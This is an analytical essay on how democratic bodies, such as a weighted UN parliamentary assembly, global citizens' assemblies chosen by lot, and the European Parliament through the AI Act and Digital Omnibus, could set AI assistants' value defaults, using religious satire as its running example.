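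Only 33 countries would have gained from the change, but they contained 79% of the world's people and paid 92% of the budget. The other 158 countries' share of the votes would have fallen from 83% to 38%. Schwartzberg argues that these countries would be better off with 38% of the votes in an assembly with real power than with 83% in one that has none.

Schwartzberg designed this formula for governments' votes, not for members of a parliament. *Oughton's Summary of Schwartzberg's Transforming the UN System* reports that he also considered the same three factors for the first, advisory stage of a world parliamentary assembly. In later stages, members would be popularly elected and, finally, chosen regardless of nationality. Schwartzberg's *Creating a World Parliamentary Assembly* (2012) develops four models for dividing the seats.

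Counting contributions may be an acceptable compromise to bring rich states into an organisation that needs their money, but it is much harder to defend for value-setting. Grimmett and Pukelsheim reject a similar use of economic output in the EU because members of a parliament "represent human beings, not economic performance". The objection is stronger for AI because the United States already hosts several of the companies that write the defaults, and under Schwartzberg's formula it would also have more votes than India on whether to change them.

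### An assembly of 800 seats

The table divides 800 seats among all 193 UN members under four rules and shows the results for five countries. It uses the UN's population estimates for 2025, in which the members' combined population is about 8.19 billion. The seat numbers are left unrounded to keep the differences visible.

| Country | Population (millions) | Equal seats | Pure proportion | One base seat plus proportion | Square root |
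|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,464 | 4.1 | 143.1 | 109.6 | 37.0 |
| United States | 347 | 4.1 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 18.0 |
| Nigeria | 238 | 4.1 | 23.2 | 18.6 | 14.9 |
| Germany | 84 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| Iceland | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.6 |

The base rule gives each of the 193 countries one seat and divides the remaining 607 of the 800 seats by population. Nigeria has 2.9% of the population, so it gets 17.6 of these plus its base seat, or 18.6 in total. The square-root rule divides all 800 seats in proportion to the square root of each country's population. Nigeria's square root is about 15,400 and the sum for all 193 countries is about 828,000, so Nigeria gets about 14.9 seats.

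The choice of rule matters most for India, which would get 37 seats under one degressive rule and 110 under another. Germany would get between seven and nine seats under every rule that counts population. It would do slightly better under the square root than under pure proportion, as would every country with fewer than about 98 million people. Only sixteen countries are larger than that, but they contain two thirds of the world's population. If each government simply wanted more seats, most would therefore vote for the square root over pure proportion.

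The two degressive rules also distribute inequality differently. With one base seat per country, a resident of Iceland has about 35 times as much representation as a resident of India, but a resident of Germany has only 15% more. The large advantages go to very small countries, so few people have them. Under the square-root rule, the Icelander has about 61 times as much representation as the Indian, and the German more than 4 times as much. The base-seat rule therefore protects small countries while keeping representation much more equal among most of the world's people, and it suits members who vote individually.

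If each country starts with one base seat, a country with only that seat cannot send both a supporter of its government and an opponent. Bummel's two base seats would reduce this problem. In a small country whose government prosecutes blasphemy, the dissident who wants help with a satire might have nobody in the chamber to speak for her, even though her country would have more seats per person than almost any other.

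### How the weights could decide the satire default

Suppose the assembly votes on whether AI assistants should write religious satire by default, and 40% of members from the sixteen countries with more than 100 million people are in favour, compared with 60% of members from all other countries. These percentages are invented. The sixteen include the United States, Japan and Brazil as well as Pakistan, Egypt and Indonesia, so their size is a poor guide to what their members would think.

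| Rule | Seats of the sixteen largest countries | Votes for the permissive default, out of 800 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal seats | 8% | 467 | Passes |
| Square root | 31% | 430 | Passes |
| One base seat plus proportion | 52% | 397 | Fails |
| Pure proportion | 66% | 375 | Fails |

People's opinions are the same in every row. Whether the assembly told assistants to write the satire or refuse it would depend on a formula that its founders had chosen years earlier, possibly before anyone thought of asking it about AI. If large and small countries swapped opinions, the results would be reversed. Some formulas are easier to justify than others, so the outcome isn't arbitrary, but the losing side would have good reason to ask for the justification. None of the four rules takes account of how much each person has at stake, so a frightened believer counts the same as an indifferent one.

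Bloc voting would exaggerate the differences. If every delegation followed its own majority, support for the permissive default under pure proportion would fall from 47% to 34%, because minorities within the large countries' delegations would not be counted. Bummel's chamber avoids this by letting members form political groups across borders.

His voting threshold matters as much as his allocation of seats. He suggests that binding laws should initially need three quarters or even four fifths of the votes in both chambers. In the example, neither a permissive nor a restrictive default would come close to that under any of the four rules, so the assembly would pass neither, and assistants would keep whatever default their developers had given them. A high threshold protects minorities from a world majority if each country decides for itself when no law passes, but here it would protect the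 developers' decisions.

### Seats for countries without free elections

The formulas so far assume that people in every country can choose who fills its seats. Using Freedom House ratings from the early 2010s, the UNPA Campaign counted about 77 UN members, with some 48% of the world's people, whose elections were doubtful at best. If these countries still had that share of the population, they would hold roughly 368 of the 800 seats (46%) under the rule of one base seat plus proportion, 384 under pure proportion, and 319 with equal seats. China alone would have 106 seats under the base-seat rule and 36 under the square-root rule.

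Bummel found in 2009 that electoral democracies would supply between 56.9% and 67.1% of the members under his four models, and concluded that fears of authoritarian regimes controlling the assembly were unfounded. That conclusion depends heavily on how India is classified. Freedom House counted it as an electoral democracy, but the V-Dem Institute, a research centre in Gothenburg, has classified it as an electoral autocracy since 2021. If V-Dem is right about India, the democratic share of seats in the example would fall from 54% to about 40%.

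Admitting every country on equal terms would give many governments a second voice, as Laurenti warned. If the 368 members voted together, they would need only 33 of the other 432 to win a simple majority. They might not vote together on satire, because an officially atheist state and a theocracy object to different kinds of mockery. They could agree more easily on a narrower rule, such as one forbidding assistants to ridicule heads of state.

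Exclusion would prevent this, but it would leave almost half the world's people without a member of parliament, including the dissident whose government jails blasphemers. She would be subject to a default that other countries' voters had chosen, which is close to what a world parliament was meant to end.

The UNPA Campaign prefers to admit members from countries without free elections, but with conditions. These members would have to come from the constitutional national parliament, including its opposition factions, and governments could not appoint them. The campaign also suggests letting the assembly judge whether its members are independent, seating them by political group, holding secret ballots, and forbidding governments from tracking how members vote or recalling members during their term.

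These conditions would achieve little in China, whose legal minor parties accept the leadership of the Communist Party. Saudi Arabia could not meet them while the king appoints its consultative assembly. Secret ballots would also prevent voters in free countries from seeing how their members had voted. A believer in Nigeria, for example, could not find out whether the member she helped elect had voted to allow the satire.

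The reasoning behind the Cambridge Compromise suggests a stricter condition. If base seats represent a country's people as a whole and proportional seats represent citizens as individuals, a country could receive its base seat on joining but gain its proportional seats only when its citizens could freely choose who filled them. Until they held free elections, the 77 countries would have 77 seats, just under 10% of the total. No bloc of appointed members could dominate the chamber, and every country could speak in it. But 1.4 billion Chinese citizens would have one seat, the same as Iceland, through no fault of their own, and a ruling party is unlikely to risk losing power at home to gain 105 more seats in the parliament.

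The right choice therefore depends on what the assembly can do. If it only advises, broad admission does little harm, because a bad majority can only make a bad recommendation. If it sets binding defaults for AI assistants, representatives of unfree countries could decide what a dissident may ask for, and the stricter condition becomes easier to defend. A UNPA that began by admitting everyone would have to take seats away from some members just as it gained real power, and those members would have strong reason to block the change.

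## World citizens' assemblies chosen by lot

An assembly could include people from China or Saudi Arabia without a free election in either country if its organisers chose the members by lot. This method, called sortition, is the basis of the modern citizens' assembly, which usually works as follows:

1. Organisers invite people at random, from a register or by picking places on a map.
2. A second lottery among those who accept produces a group that matches the population in age, gender, education and other traits. This is stratified random selection.
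3. Members read briefing material, hear experts and discuss the question in small groups with a facilitator, who sees to it that everyone can speak.
4. They draft recommendations and vote on them.

DemocracyNext's *The European Citizens' Assembly* argues that the usual reasons for citizens' assemblies apply to the European Union at least as well as to a single state. Other advocates want such assemblies for the whole world.

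### The case for a lottery instead of an election

Dryzek, Bächtiger and Milewicz, in *Toward a Deliberative Global Citizens' Assembly* (2011), accept the basic justifications for global democracy but reject the campaigners' preference for an elected assembly. De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues summarise their reasons in *The Global Climate Assembly* (2025). The United States might not accept a world parliament that challenged its own institutions, and China might see a world election as a threat to its sovereignty. One electoral system would be hard to design for such different societies. Elected members would represent so many people, so far away, that voters could hardly hold them to account, and the members would tend to compete for their own countries' interests. Choosing members by lot doesn't require any state to hold an election, and those members don't have to please voters at home.

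The point about accountability is weaker than the others. If voters can barely hold a distant member of parliament to account, they have even less control over an assembly member they did not choose and cannot remove.

The point about national interests matters more for some subjects than for others. In *Towards Global Cooperation*, Vlerick describes the issues that need global policy as typically cooperation problems, in which each party is tempted to leave the effort to others. He expects an assembly chosen by lot to take a long-term view in the global interest. His argument fits climate change well but fits the satire case badly, because the dissident and the offended believer want different defaults, and better cooperation would not give both of them what they want.

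### The Global Assembly of 2021

A group of civil society organisations tried the idea ten years after the article appeared. Their Global Assembly brought 100 people together online between October and December 2021 to discuss how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated the assembly in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, and some of her colleagues had advocated citizens' assemblies, so their criticisms are unlikely to come from hostility to the idea.

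The organisers used an algorithm to pick 100 points on the world map, weighted by population. China and India got 18 points each and the United States five. The points fell in only 49 countries and territories, with none in Haiti or the Pacific islands. Near each point a local organisation, the "community host", recruited several candidates. A second lottery among the 675 candidates then picked one person per point, so that the members together resembled the world's population in gender, age, education and attitude to climate change. According to UNA-UK, 70% of the members earned $10 a day or less.

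The second lottery could only choose among people whom the hosts had found. Hosts were supposed to recruit people at least two steps removed from themselves, but the pandemic, street crime and armed conflict made this difficult, and some recruited friends, or relatives of acquaintances. Hosts in authoritarian countries struggled to approach strangers about a political event. Choosing members by lot avoids the need for a free election in such places, but people still have to feel safe enough to take part.

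Members of the Global Assembly spent 68 hours in sessions over 11 weeks, mostly in groups of four to six. Its facilitation guide records that 98 of the 100 members finished. The organisers paid them and provided internet access and interpreters to those who needed them. English was the common language, so native speakers could answer at once while others waited for an interpreter, and many members felt intimidated. The evaluators focused their interviews on disadvantaged members, so this experience may have been less common than the interviews suggest. But interpretation would probably hinder a debate about satire more than one about renewable energy, because jokes translate badly.

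The evaluators mainly criticise the assembly for often resembling a classroom. Members treated facilitators as teachers and seldom questioned the experts. Although 32% of members had said that climate change was not a global crisis, the evaluators found no climate denial in the discussions they analysed, and no deep criticism of capitalism. De Pryck and colleagues point out that the recruitment question could mean different things in translation, so a "no" did not necessarily indicate scepticism. They also suspect that the expert evidence narrowed the debate. Five of the nine members of the committee that advised on this evidence were based in Europe or North America, and the committee wanted to focus on what people could do within five years. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*, the committee also chose the assembly's question.

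Whoever writes the assembly's question and briefing keeps much of the influence that a lottery is meant to spread among citizens. An assembly that spent weeks on "AI and religious hatred" might well recommend a different default for how AI handles satire than one that spent weeks on "AI and the censorship of comedy".

The members produced a *People's Declaration*, which called among other things for climate education in schools and support for poorer countries during the energy transition. They presented an interim version to the UN climate summit in Glasgow on 1 November 2021 and approved the final text on 18 December, about five weeks after the summit ended. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, praised the assembly, but no country endorsed it and it led to no summit decision. The evaluators found only 56 online articles in English about the assembly, 18 of them in media from the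 Global South.

### A second assembly in 2026

A second world assembly, on food and climate, met online from 17 January to 14 March 2026. It had 105 members from more than 60 countries, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*. According to *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026), the members were chosen by a lottery that slightly over-represented regions threatened by climate change, and they met for 14 three-hour sessions.

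Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation, one of the groups behind the project, reports the results in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026). The members agreed on 22 "calls to action", each with at least 85% support. Support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming moved by 29 percentage points during the discussions. Wilson takes this as proof that people "get there by themselves" when they have time and evidence. The shift shows that many members changed their minds, but the organisers would have needed a second group with different briefing material to find out how much the choice of evidence contributed.

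This assembly was better connected to governments than its predecessor, though governments can still disregard its findings. PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025) announced that Brazil, which presided over the 2025 UN climate summit, would link local assemblies to a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly and have the findings formally presented at the mid-year climate talks in Bonn.

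### Proposals for AI

Campaigners want a similar connection to the UN's talks on AI. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies et al., 2026) asks the leaders of AI governance to create "docking points", places in the official process where they would hear and consider the results of public deliberation. The white paper came out in July 2026, as the Geneva talks opened. In September the campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, was holding workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

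One Project, an organisation co-founded by the software entrepreneur Justin Rosenstein, proposes a much more powerful institution in *How to Make AI Serve the Public*. Its Global AI Assembly, or GAIA, would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and have two main parts. Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, together with other participatory methods, would set goals and "red lines" for AI and decide how to share the wealth it creates. A technical body answerable to the assemblies would turn those decisions into enforceable standards. Cities and states would have their own assemblies for local matters, such as whether to allow a data centre.

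This division of labour would suit the satire case. The assembly would decide whether assistants should write the satire by default, and the technical body would work out how to test whether a model complied. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* supports a similar division, arguing that assemblies can develop norms about safety and responsibility but are too slow and know too little to diagnose a technical incident.

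Existing governments and institutions would do most of the enforcing. One Project lists controls on advanced chips, regulation such as the EU's AI Act, taxes, lawsuits, local agreements and public shareholdings in AI companies. Only the shareholdings would give the public power inside a company. Under the other measures, the assembly's decisions would bind a company only if a government or court was willing to act on them. A government that disliked the decision on satire could decline to use its chip controls to enforce it.

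One Project also says that GAIA could work without autocratic states such as China, because a few democracies control the supply of chips. That may be true of enforcement, but the organisers would then have to leave people in those states out of the lottery or recruit them without their governments' cooperation. Leaving them out would give up one of sortition's main advantages over an election. One Project does not settle how many members the assemblies would have or how to divide places among countries.

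According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested replacing OpenAI's appointed board members with a citizens' assembly drawn from all over the world, or adding such an assembly to the board. This would not need a treaty. If the assembly had the board's powers, it could change the default on satire directly, but only for OpenAI's products.

### Polls and deliberation

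A poll records what people think now, while an assembly is meant to show what they would think after learning about a question and debating it. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) used both in French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers surveyed 734 residents and convened 40 citizens, who produced 20 proposals.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that collects public views on AI, runs the Global Dialogues. These are closer to a poll than to a citizens' assembly, although participants can also vote on one another's ideas. The ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. CIP recruited them through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies. 67% of them were under 35, and CIP does not present the results as a representative opinion poll.

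Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide "the rules everyone lives under". Asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide for themselves. These answers concern how much power AI should have, so they give a developer little guidance on defaults that require choosing among competing values, such as the one for satire.

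CIP hopes the findings will inform policy conversations but does not report that any developer has acted on this round. One Project credits another CIP programme, the Alignment Assemblies, with shaping guidelines for AI behaviour at Anthropic and OpenAI, but does not name a guideline that changed. It also notes that the experiments in democratic input that OpenAI funded in 2023 never became binding.

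### What 100 or 1,000 people can represent

Suppose that organisers draw *n* people purely at random from a world in which a share *p* holds some view. The share of members who hold it will typically miss *p* by about

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and in 95% of draws it will be within 1.96 times that amount. If opinion is evenly divided, the formula gives 5 percentage points for 100 people, so the margin of error is about 10 points either way. For 1,000 people it is about 3 points. The table uses odd numbers of members to rule out ties.

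| | 101 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error when opinion is evenly divided | 9.8 points | 3.1 points |
| Chance that most members oppose a default that 52% of people support | 34% | 10% |
| Chance that a group with 1% of the world's people has no member | 36% | Under 0.01% |
| Chance that a group with 0.1% of the world's people has no member | 90% | 37% |

An assembly of about 100 can therefore show whether a view is common or rare, but it is a poor way to settle a close question. It would also probably include nobody from a religious minority of eight million people, who might have more at stake in the default on satire than anyone else. Stratification can guarantee the right number of women or people over 60, and it makes the result more accurate where opinion varies with those traits, but it doesn't help groups without a quota.

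The formula accounts only for random error, not for the bias that arises when hosts recruit their friends or a survey reaches mostly young internet users. A larger sample does not remove this bias. Discussion is also harder to organise in a larger assembly. Split into groups of five, 1,000 members would need 200 facilitators at a time, plus interpreters.

Organisers could give more places to the people most affected, as they did for regions threatened by climate change. *How to constitute global citizens forums* considers selecting members by how affected they are and by diversity of viewpoint, and suggests combining methods. The political scientist Farsan Ghassim objects, in a discussion reported by Democracy Without Borders, that "any deviation from randomness chips away at legitimacy". For satire, this approach would raise the same dispute as weighted voting over whose stakes count.

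### Lafont's objection and the defenders' reply

Even a perfectly drawn assembly might lack the right to decide for everyone else. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont points out that a random sample resembles the public when it first meets, but that weeks of briefing and argument then change its members' minds, as they are meant to. The members may end up with views that most people reject, and the rest of the public has not gone through the reasoning behind those views. If the assembly's decision is binding, everyone else has to defer blindly to a few people whom they did not choose and cannot remove. Lafont calls this a shortcut because it bypasses the work of persuading the public.

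An equal chance of selection does little to answer her concern, because in a world lottery for 100 places, an adult's chance would be less than one in 50 million. The CIP survey also suggests that many people would share her concern. Only 8.4% most wanted another human to make community decisions on their behalf, although the question did not mention assemblies chosen by lot.

Defenders reply that this deference need not be blind. De Pryck and colleagues cite the political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren, who argue that an assembly can influence the public if people see its members as "people like them" who have studied the question more closely. A Nigerian believer might reasonably trust a panel that included people like him more than he trusts OpenAI's staff. But he would first have to hear of the assembly, and few people heard of the one in 2021. His trust would also depend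 on what "like him" means, because someone of his age, sex and income may have quite different views about blasphemy.

Defenders can add that people already defer to juries, parliaments and, on AI values, to companies. In his foreword to the evaluation by Curato and colleagues, Dryzek asks readers to compare the Global Assembly with the other, highly problematic ways citizens can take part in global governance, and not only with an ideal. By that standard, a world assembly would be a clear improvement on leaving the drafting to company staff. But a better procedure may still not give the assembly the right to bind several billion people who had no part in it.

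A public vote on the assembly's proposal would answer Lafont's objection more directly, and One Project lists referendums as a way to ratify the results of deliberation. But a world referendum would bring back much of what Dryzek and colleagues wanted to avoid, because China would have to allow its citizens a free vote and Americans would have to accept the result.

Lafont herself supports assemblies that advise the public instead of deciding for it, for example by challenging a majority's view or drawing attention to a neglected issue. Bummel also wants them to be advisory. Under a plan he helped to write, any UN body could convene a global citizens' assembly, and official replies to its recommendations could be mandatory. If AI companies also had to reply, a believer who disagreed with an assembly's advice on satire could dispute both the advice and the company's reply. The company would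 still set the default, but it would have to defend its choice in public.

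## What the European Parliament shows

Nobody has tried a world parliament, and the European Parliament is the fullest test so far of elected lawmaking across states. Voters in several European countries have elected it since 1979, and its laws now bind AI companies. The EU has more than 450 million citizens in 27 countries, who last elected the Parliament in June 2024, according to Katsanidou's *Stock-taking of the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2025).

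### From consultation to lawmaking

The Parliament began as the Common Assembly of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six states jointly ran their coal and steel industries. According to the University of Nicosia's *History of the European Parliament (EP)*, it first met on 10 September 1952, with 78 members and no legislative powers. National parliaments chose the members from their own ranks. But the founding treaty already called them representatives of the peoples and, according to CVCE's *European Parliament* (1997), allowed each state to hold direct elections instead. In 1958 the assembly grew and began to serve two more European communities.

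Its supporters then disagreed about whether elections or powers should come first. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) sets out the dilemma: an assembly of appointees had a weak claim to make law, but voters might see no point in electing an assembly that decided nothing. The Parliament gained some control over the budget in the 1970s, and then governments agreed to elections. The vote of June 1979 did not change its formal powers. According to the research service's *Historiography of the European Parliament*, important legislative authority came only in 1987. It then grew in three steps:

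1. From 1987 the Parliament could amend proposals in some fields, but the member governments, acting in the Council, could override it.
2. From 1993 the Council lost that override in a limited number of fields, so a law there needed the agreement of both. This procedure is called codecision.
3. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, extended codecision to some 45 more fields and made it the normal procedure.

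The Parliament Magazine's *In My Day* describes the result as a two-chamber system in which the Parliament and the Council have equal roles in nearly every field.

Campaigners for a UN parliamentary assembly can fairly cite the European Parliament as proof that a consultative body can become a legislature. But the change took 57 years, among governments that had already committed themselves to closer union, and each extension of the Parliament's powers required a treaty that every member state ratified. At the same pace, a UN assembly founded in 2027 would reach equality with governments in 2084. The Parliament also gained its first real lawmaking power eight years after its first election, which is evidence against Falk and Strauss's hope that election alone would give an assembly authority over states.

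The Parliament still lacks several powers that national parliaments have. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can formally propose most laws. If most members of the Parliament wanted a law on whether AI assistants should write religious satire, they would first have to persuade the Commission to propose it. The Parliament can reject the governments' nominee for Commission president but cannot put forward its own. The EU has no police force or army and relies on national administrations to carry out most of its laws. Its budget is also small. *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* (Moravcsik, 2002) put the ceiling at about 1.3% of the member states' combined economic output.

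### Turnout and second-order elections

| | 1979 | 1984 | 1989 | 1994 | 1999 | 2004 | 2009 | 2014 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member states | 9 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 25 | 27 | 28 | 28 | 27 |
| Turnout (%) | 62.0 | 59.0 | 58.4 | 56.7 | 49.5 | 45.5 | 43.0 | 42.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |

Turnout fell at every election until 2014, while the Parliament was gaining most of its powers, so extra power did not by itself attract voters. Enlargement explains some of the fall, because turnout has been low in many of the countries that joined from 2004 onwards. In 2024, turnout ranged from 21.35% in Croatia to 89.01% in Belgium, where voting is compulsory. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Turnout at EP elections* (2024) finds similar long declines in national elections and in American mid-term elections, which also had a sharp upturn in 2018.

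The issues people vote on may matter more than turnout. After the first European Parliament election, Reif and Schmitt argued in *Nine Second-Order National Elections* (1980) that voters would treat European elections as extra national ones as long as national politics decided "everything really important". With less at stake, fewer people vote, and those who do can punish their government or support a small party at little risk. Wondreys summarises the expected pattern as losses for governing and large parties, gains for smaller ones, and lower turnout.

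Later tests mostly support this. *The European Parliament Elections of June 2004* (Schmitt, 2005) found the same pattern in Western Europe but very different results in eight new member countries in Central and Eastern Europe. *Explaining the outcome* (De Sio, Russo and Franklin) found that second-order factors still mattered in 2019, despite the jump in turnout.

A world election would probably have the same problem, since national governments would still control taxes, schools and police. A Nigerian might vote for an opposition candidate because of fuel prices and help elect someone who later votes on satire. That member would have an electoral mandate, which no AI company has, but the election result would be very little evidence of what Nigerians want from an AI assistant.

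### Whether members divide by country or by party

Once elected, members mostly vote with their political allies from other countries. Hix, Noury and Roland (2007), in *Democratic politics in the European parliament*, studied more than 12,000 recorded votes between 1979 and 2004. They measured how united each political group was with an agreement index. If *T* members of a group vote yes, vote no or abstain, and *L* is the largest of those three numbers, the index is

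(*L* − ½(*T* − *L*)) / *T*

It is 1 when everyone votes the same way and 0 when the group splits evenly three ways. A group of 100 with 80 in favour, 15 against and 5 abstaining scores (80 − 10) / 100 = 0.7.

The transnational groups were highly cohesive, the left–right divide dominated voting, and cohesion rose as the Parliament gained power. Hix and colleagues suggest that like-minded members form stable groups because this helps them compete over EU policy. The pattern held after ten countries joined in 2004. Hix and Noury (2008), in *After Enlargement*, found that ideology predicted votes best even on the Services Directive, a disputed law on cross-border services, though nationality played a role.

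Recorded votes are limited evidence, because the Parliament did not record every vote in those years and members sometimes vote strategically, with the final compromise in mind. Still, the finding is strong evidence against the fear that an elected international chamber must divide into national blocs. It may not carry over to every subject or to a world parliament. Religious satire, for example, doesn't fit the left–right divide well. European members could also build on socialist, liberal and Christian democratic parties that already resembled one another, while a world parliament would contain many parties with no obvious counterpart abroad.

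### The dispute over a democratic deficit

Even with an elected parliament, the EU faces the charge that it is undemocratic. Follesdal and Hix (2006), in *Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, break the usual complaint into five claims:

1. Ministers who make law in Brussels escape the control of their national parliaments.
2. The European Parliament is too weak to make up for this.
3. No election is really about European policy.
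4. The EU is too distant for citizens to understand or identify with.
5. As a result, it adopts policies that most citizens in many of its countries do not support.

Moravcsik thinks critics compare the EU with an ideal that no real democracy meets. The EU's powers are narrow, and in 2002 an ordinary law needed at least 74% of the weighted votes in the Council, more than any national legislature required. Elected governments instruct the ministers who cast those votes and can recall them. The most independent EU bodies handle matters such as central banking and competition law. Many democracies also keep such matters away from elections, because the decisions require expertise, protect minorities or would otherwise attract well-organised lobbies.

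He also doubts that more participation would help. The EU was not mainly responsible for any of the five issues that mattered most to West European voters: health care, education, law and order, pensions and social security, and taxation. He thinks people don't vote because EU business doesn't interest them, and that asking them to vote on it anyway produces poorly informed decisions.

Follesdal and Hix concede that EU policies may be close to what the average European voter wants, but they argue that this is not enough. A benevolent ruler might also give people what they want, but nothing would ensure that he or his successor continued to do so. Competition for office gives rulers a reason to remain responsive, but the EU has no opposition waiting to replace its leaders. A citizen who dislikes EU policy therefore has trouble opposing it without opposing the EU itself.

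They add that people form their preferences partly through political argument. An issue may seem dull because no party has campaigned on it, so low interest cannot justify keeping it out of elections. They accept that independent experts may be the right people to apply agreed safety standards, where there are few correct answers. But they want voters to be able to choose between rival leaders and programmes when a policy creates winners and losers.

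On AI values, their reply is stronger than Moravcsik's defence. His defence would fit an agency that tests whether assistants refuse to help make pathogens. It fits the satire default badly, because either the dissident or the believer will lose, and both care a great deal. It also relies on the governments in the Council being elected, and a world institution could not assume that of its members.

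### What the Parliament won and lost in the AI Act

The AI Act is the clearest case so far of a transnational parliament helping to decide what AI may do. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act* reports that members had rejected a late attempt by the centre-right European People's Party to let police use live biometric tracking, which identifies people by physical traits such as their faces.

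The Parliament then had to bargain with the Council.

| Subject | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public places | Complete ban | Police may use it for listed purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack |
| AI that infers emotions | Banned in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medicine and safety |
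| Collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV | Banned | Banned |
| Assessing a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights | Required of most organisations that use one | Required mainly of public bodies and private providers of public services |
| General-purpose models | Developers of all such models must assess and reduce risks | Documentation for most models; risk assessment only for the most powerful |

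The Parliament's largest loss was on surveillance. Its June 2023 statement, reprinted in IO+'s *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*, announced a "full ban" on biometric surveillance, but its statement on the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, announced "limits" on its use by police. The rights assessments and the rules for general-purpose models survived in narrower form. Neither had been in the Commission's proposal, so the Parliament influenced the law's content as well as approving it.

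Negotiators settled the last differences in a 37-hour closed session, according to Agence Europe (2024). On 13 March 2024 the Parliament approved the result by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. A voter who cared about facial recognition could see that the Parliament had given way but could not easily find out who had conceded what, or what they got in return.

### The Digital Omnibus and the nudification ban

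Parts of this settlement changed before they took effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act and delay some of its duties. The Parliament gave final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the law has been in force since 27 July. According to the Parliament's statement on the vote, *AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that rank job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights moves to the 2027 date.

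The Parliament and the Council rejected the Commission's plan for a conditional delay and insisted on fixed dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The digital rights network EDRi welcomes the decision to keep a public register of systems that developers consider not to be high-risk, but objects that developers will have to disclose less in it (*AI Omnibus analysis*, 2026).

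The Omnibus also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to the scandal over Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. Michael McNamara, an Irish member who helped steer the law through the Parliament, campaigned for the ban. Governments wanted it too. Comments compiled by the Council of the EU (2026) record that Slovenia supported Spain's efforts to prohibit such content. Because legislators largely agreed on the ban, they added it in well under a year, whereas the dispute over police surveillance had lasted more than two years.

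### How far the rules reach into a model

Most of the AI Act governs how companies sell and use AI systems. *Framework for Democratic AI Governance* (Ojanen, Björk and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU's approach as largely product legislation and warns that rules focused on finished products may leave politically important choices about design and training to companies. The Act's high-risk duties apply to an employer who uses a model to rank applicants, but not to a comedian who uses the same model to write jokes. The Act does not specify what the developer should make the model value in either case.

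The nudification ban goes further, applying both to systems intended to make such images and to general systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make them without adequate safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists "refusal training" among the possible safeguards, alongside cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and restricting use. Legislators have thus set values for AI by fixing a limit on what a system may produce, and some developers may have to retrain their models to comply.

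Even so, the limit applies to a model's behaviour, and the developer chooses how to meet it. A model that would still generate the images without its filter could comply as long as the filter worked reliably. The code of practice for general-purpose models is closer to a company's rulebook, since it calls for developers of the most powerful models to tell the EU's AI Office which principles a model should follow and what it should refuse. But the code is voluntary, the Parliament did not vote on it, and companies choose the principles themselves.

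None of these rules settles the default on religious satire. The ban on intimate images leaves room for crude caricature, because it does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible depictions. Otherwise, European users get whatever default the developer has chosen, within national law. The Parliament could not simply vote to change it. The Omnibus rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the internal market, and a law on satire might need the same basis. Differences between national laws could provide it. Ireland abolished its offence of blasphemy after a referendum in 2018, while German law still punishes insults to a religion that are likely to disturb the public peace. If the two countries imposed conflicting duties on AI assistants, the EU could argue that companies needed a single rule, and Europeans would then settle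 a religious dispute as a question of trade.

The Act applies to foreign developers that sell in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Through the Brussels effect, a European rule on satire could therefore also affect people who cannot vote for the Parliament.

### Conditions missing elsewhere

A world parliament would have to do without several things that helped the European one:

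- **Democratic members.** The EU admits only democracies, so national voters can normally remove the governments that sit in the Council. Roughly half the world's states offer no such control.
- **Shared courts.** National courts apply EU law and follow the European Court of Justice in interpreting it. The International Court of Justice decides disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and no citizen or company can bring a case there.
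- **Wealth.** Moravcsik notes that the EU overcame resistance to new projects partly with large payments to reluctant members. World incomes differ far more than European ones, so similar payments would cost rich countries much more.
- **An existing union.** The assembly of 1952 belonged to a community that already had authority over coal and steel, and its successor gained a share in powers that the union had accumulated. Companies also obey EU law because they want to sell in its market. The UN has neither a common market nor comparable lawmaking powers to share.

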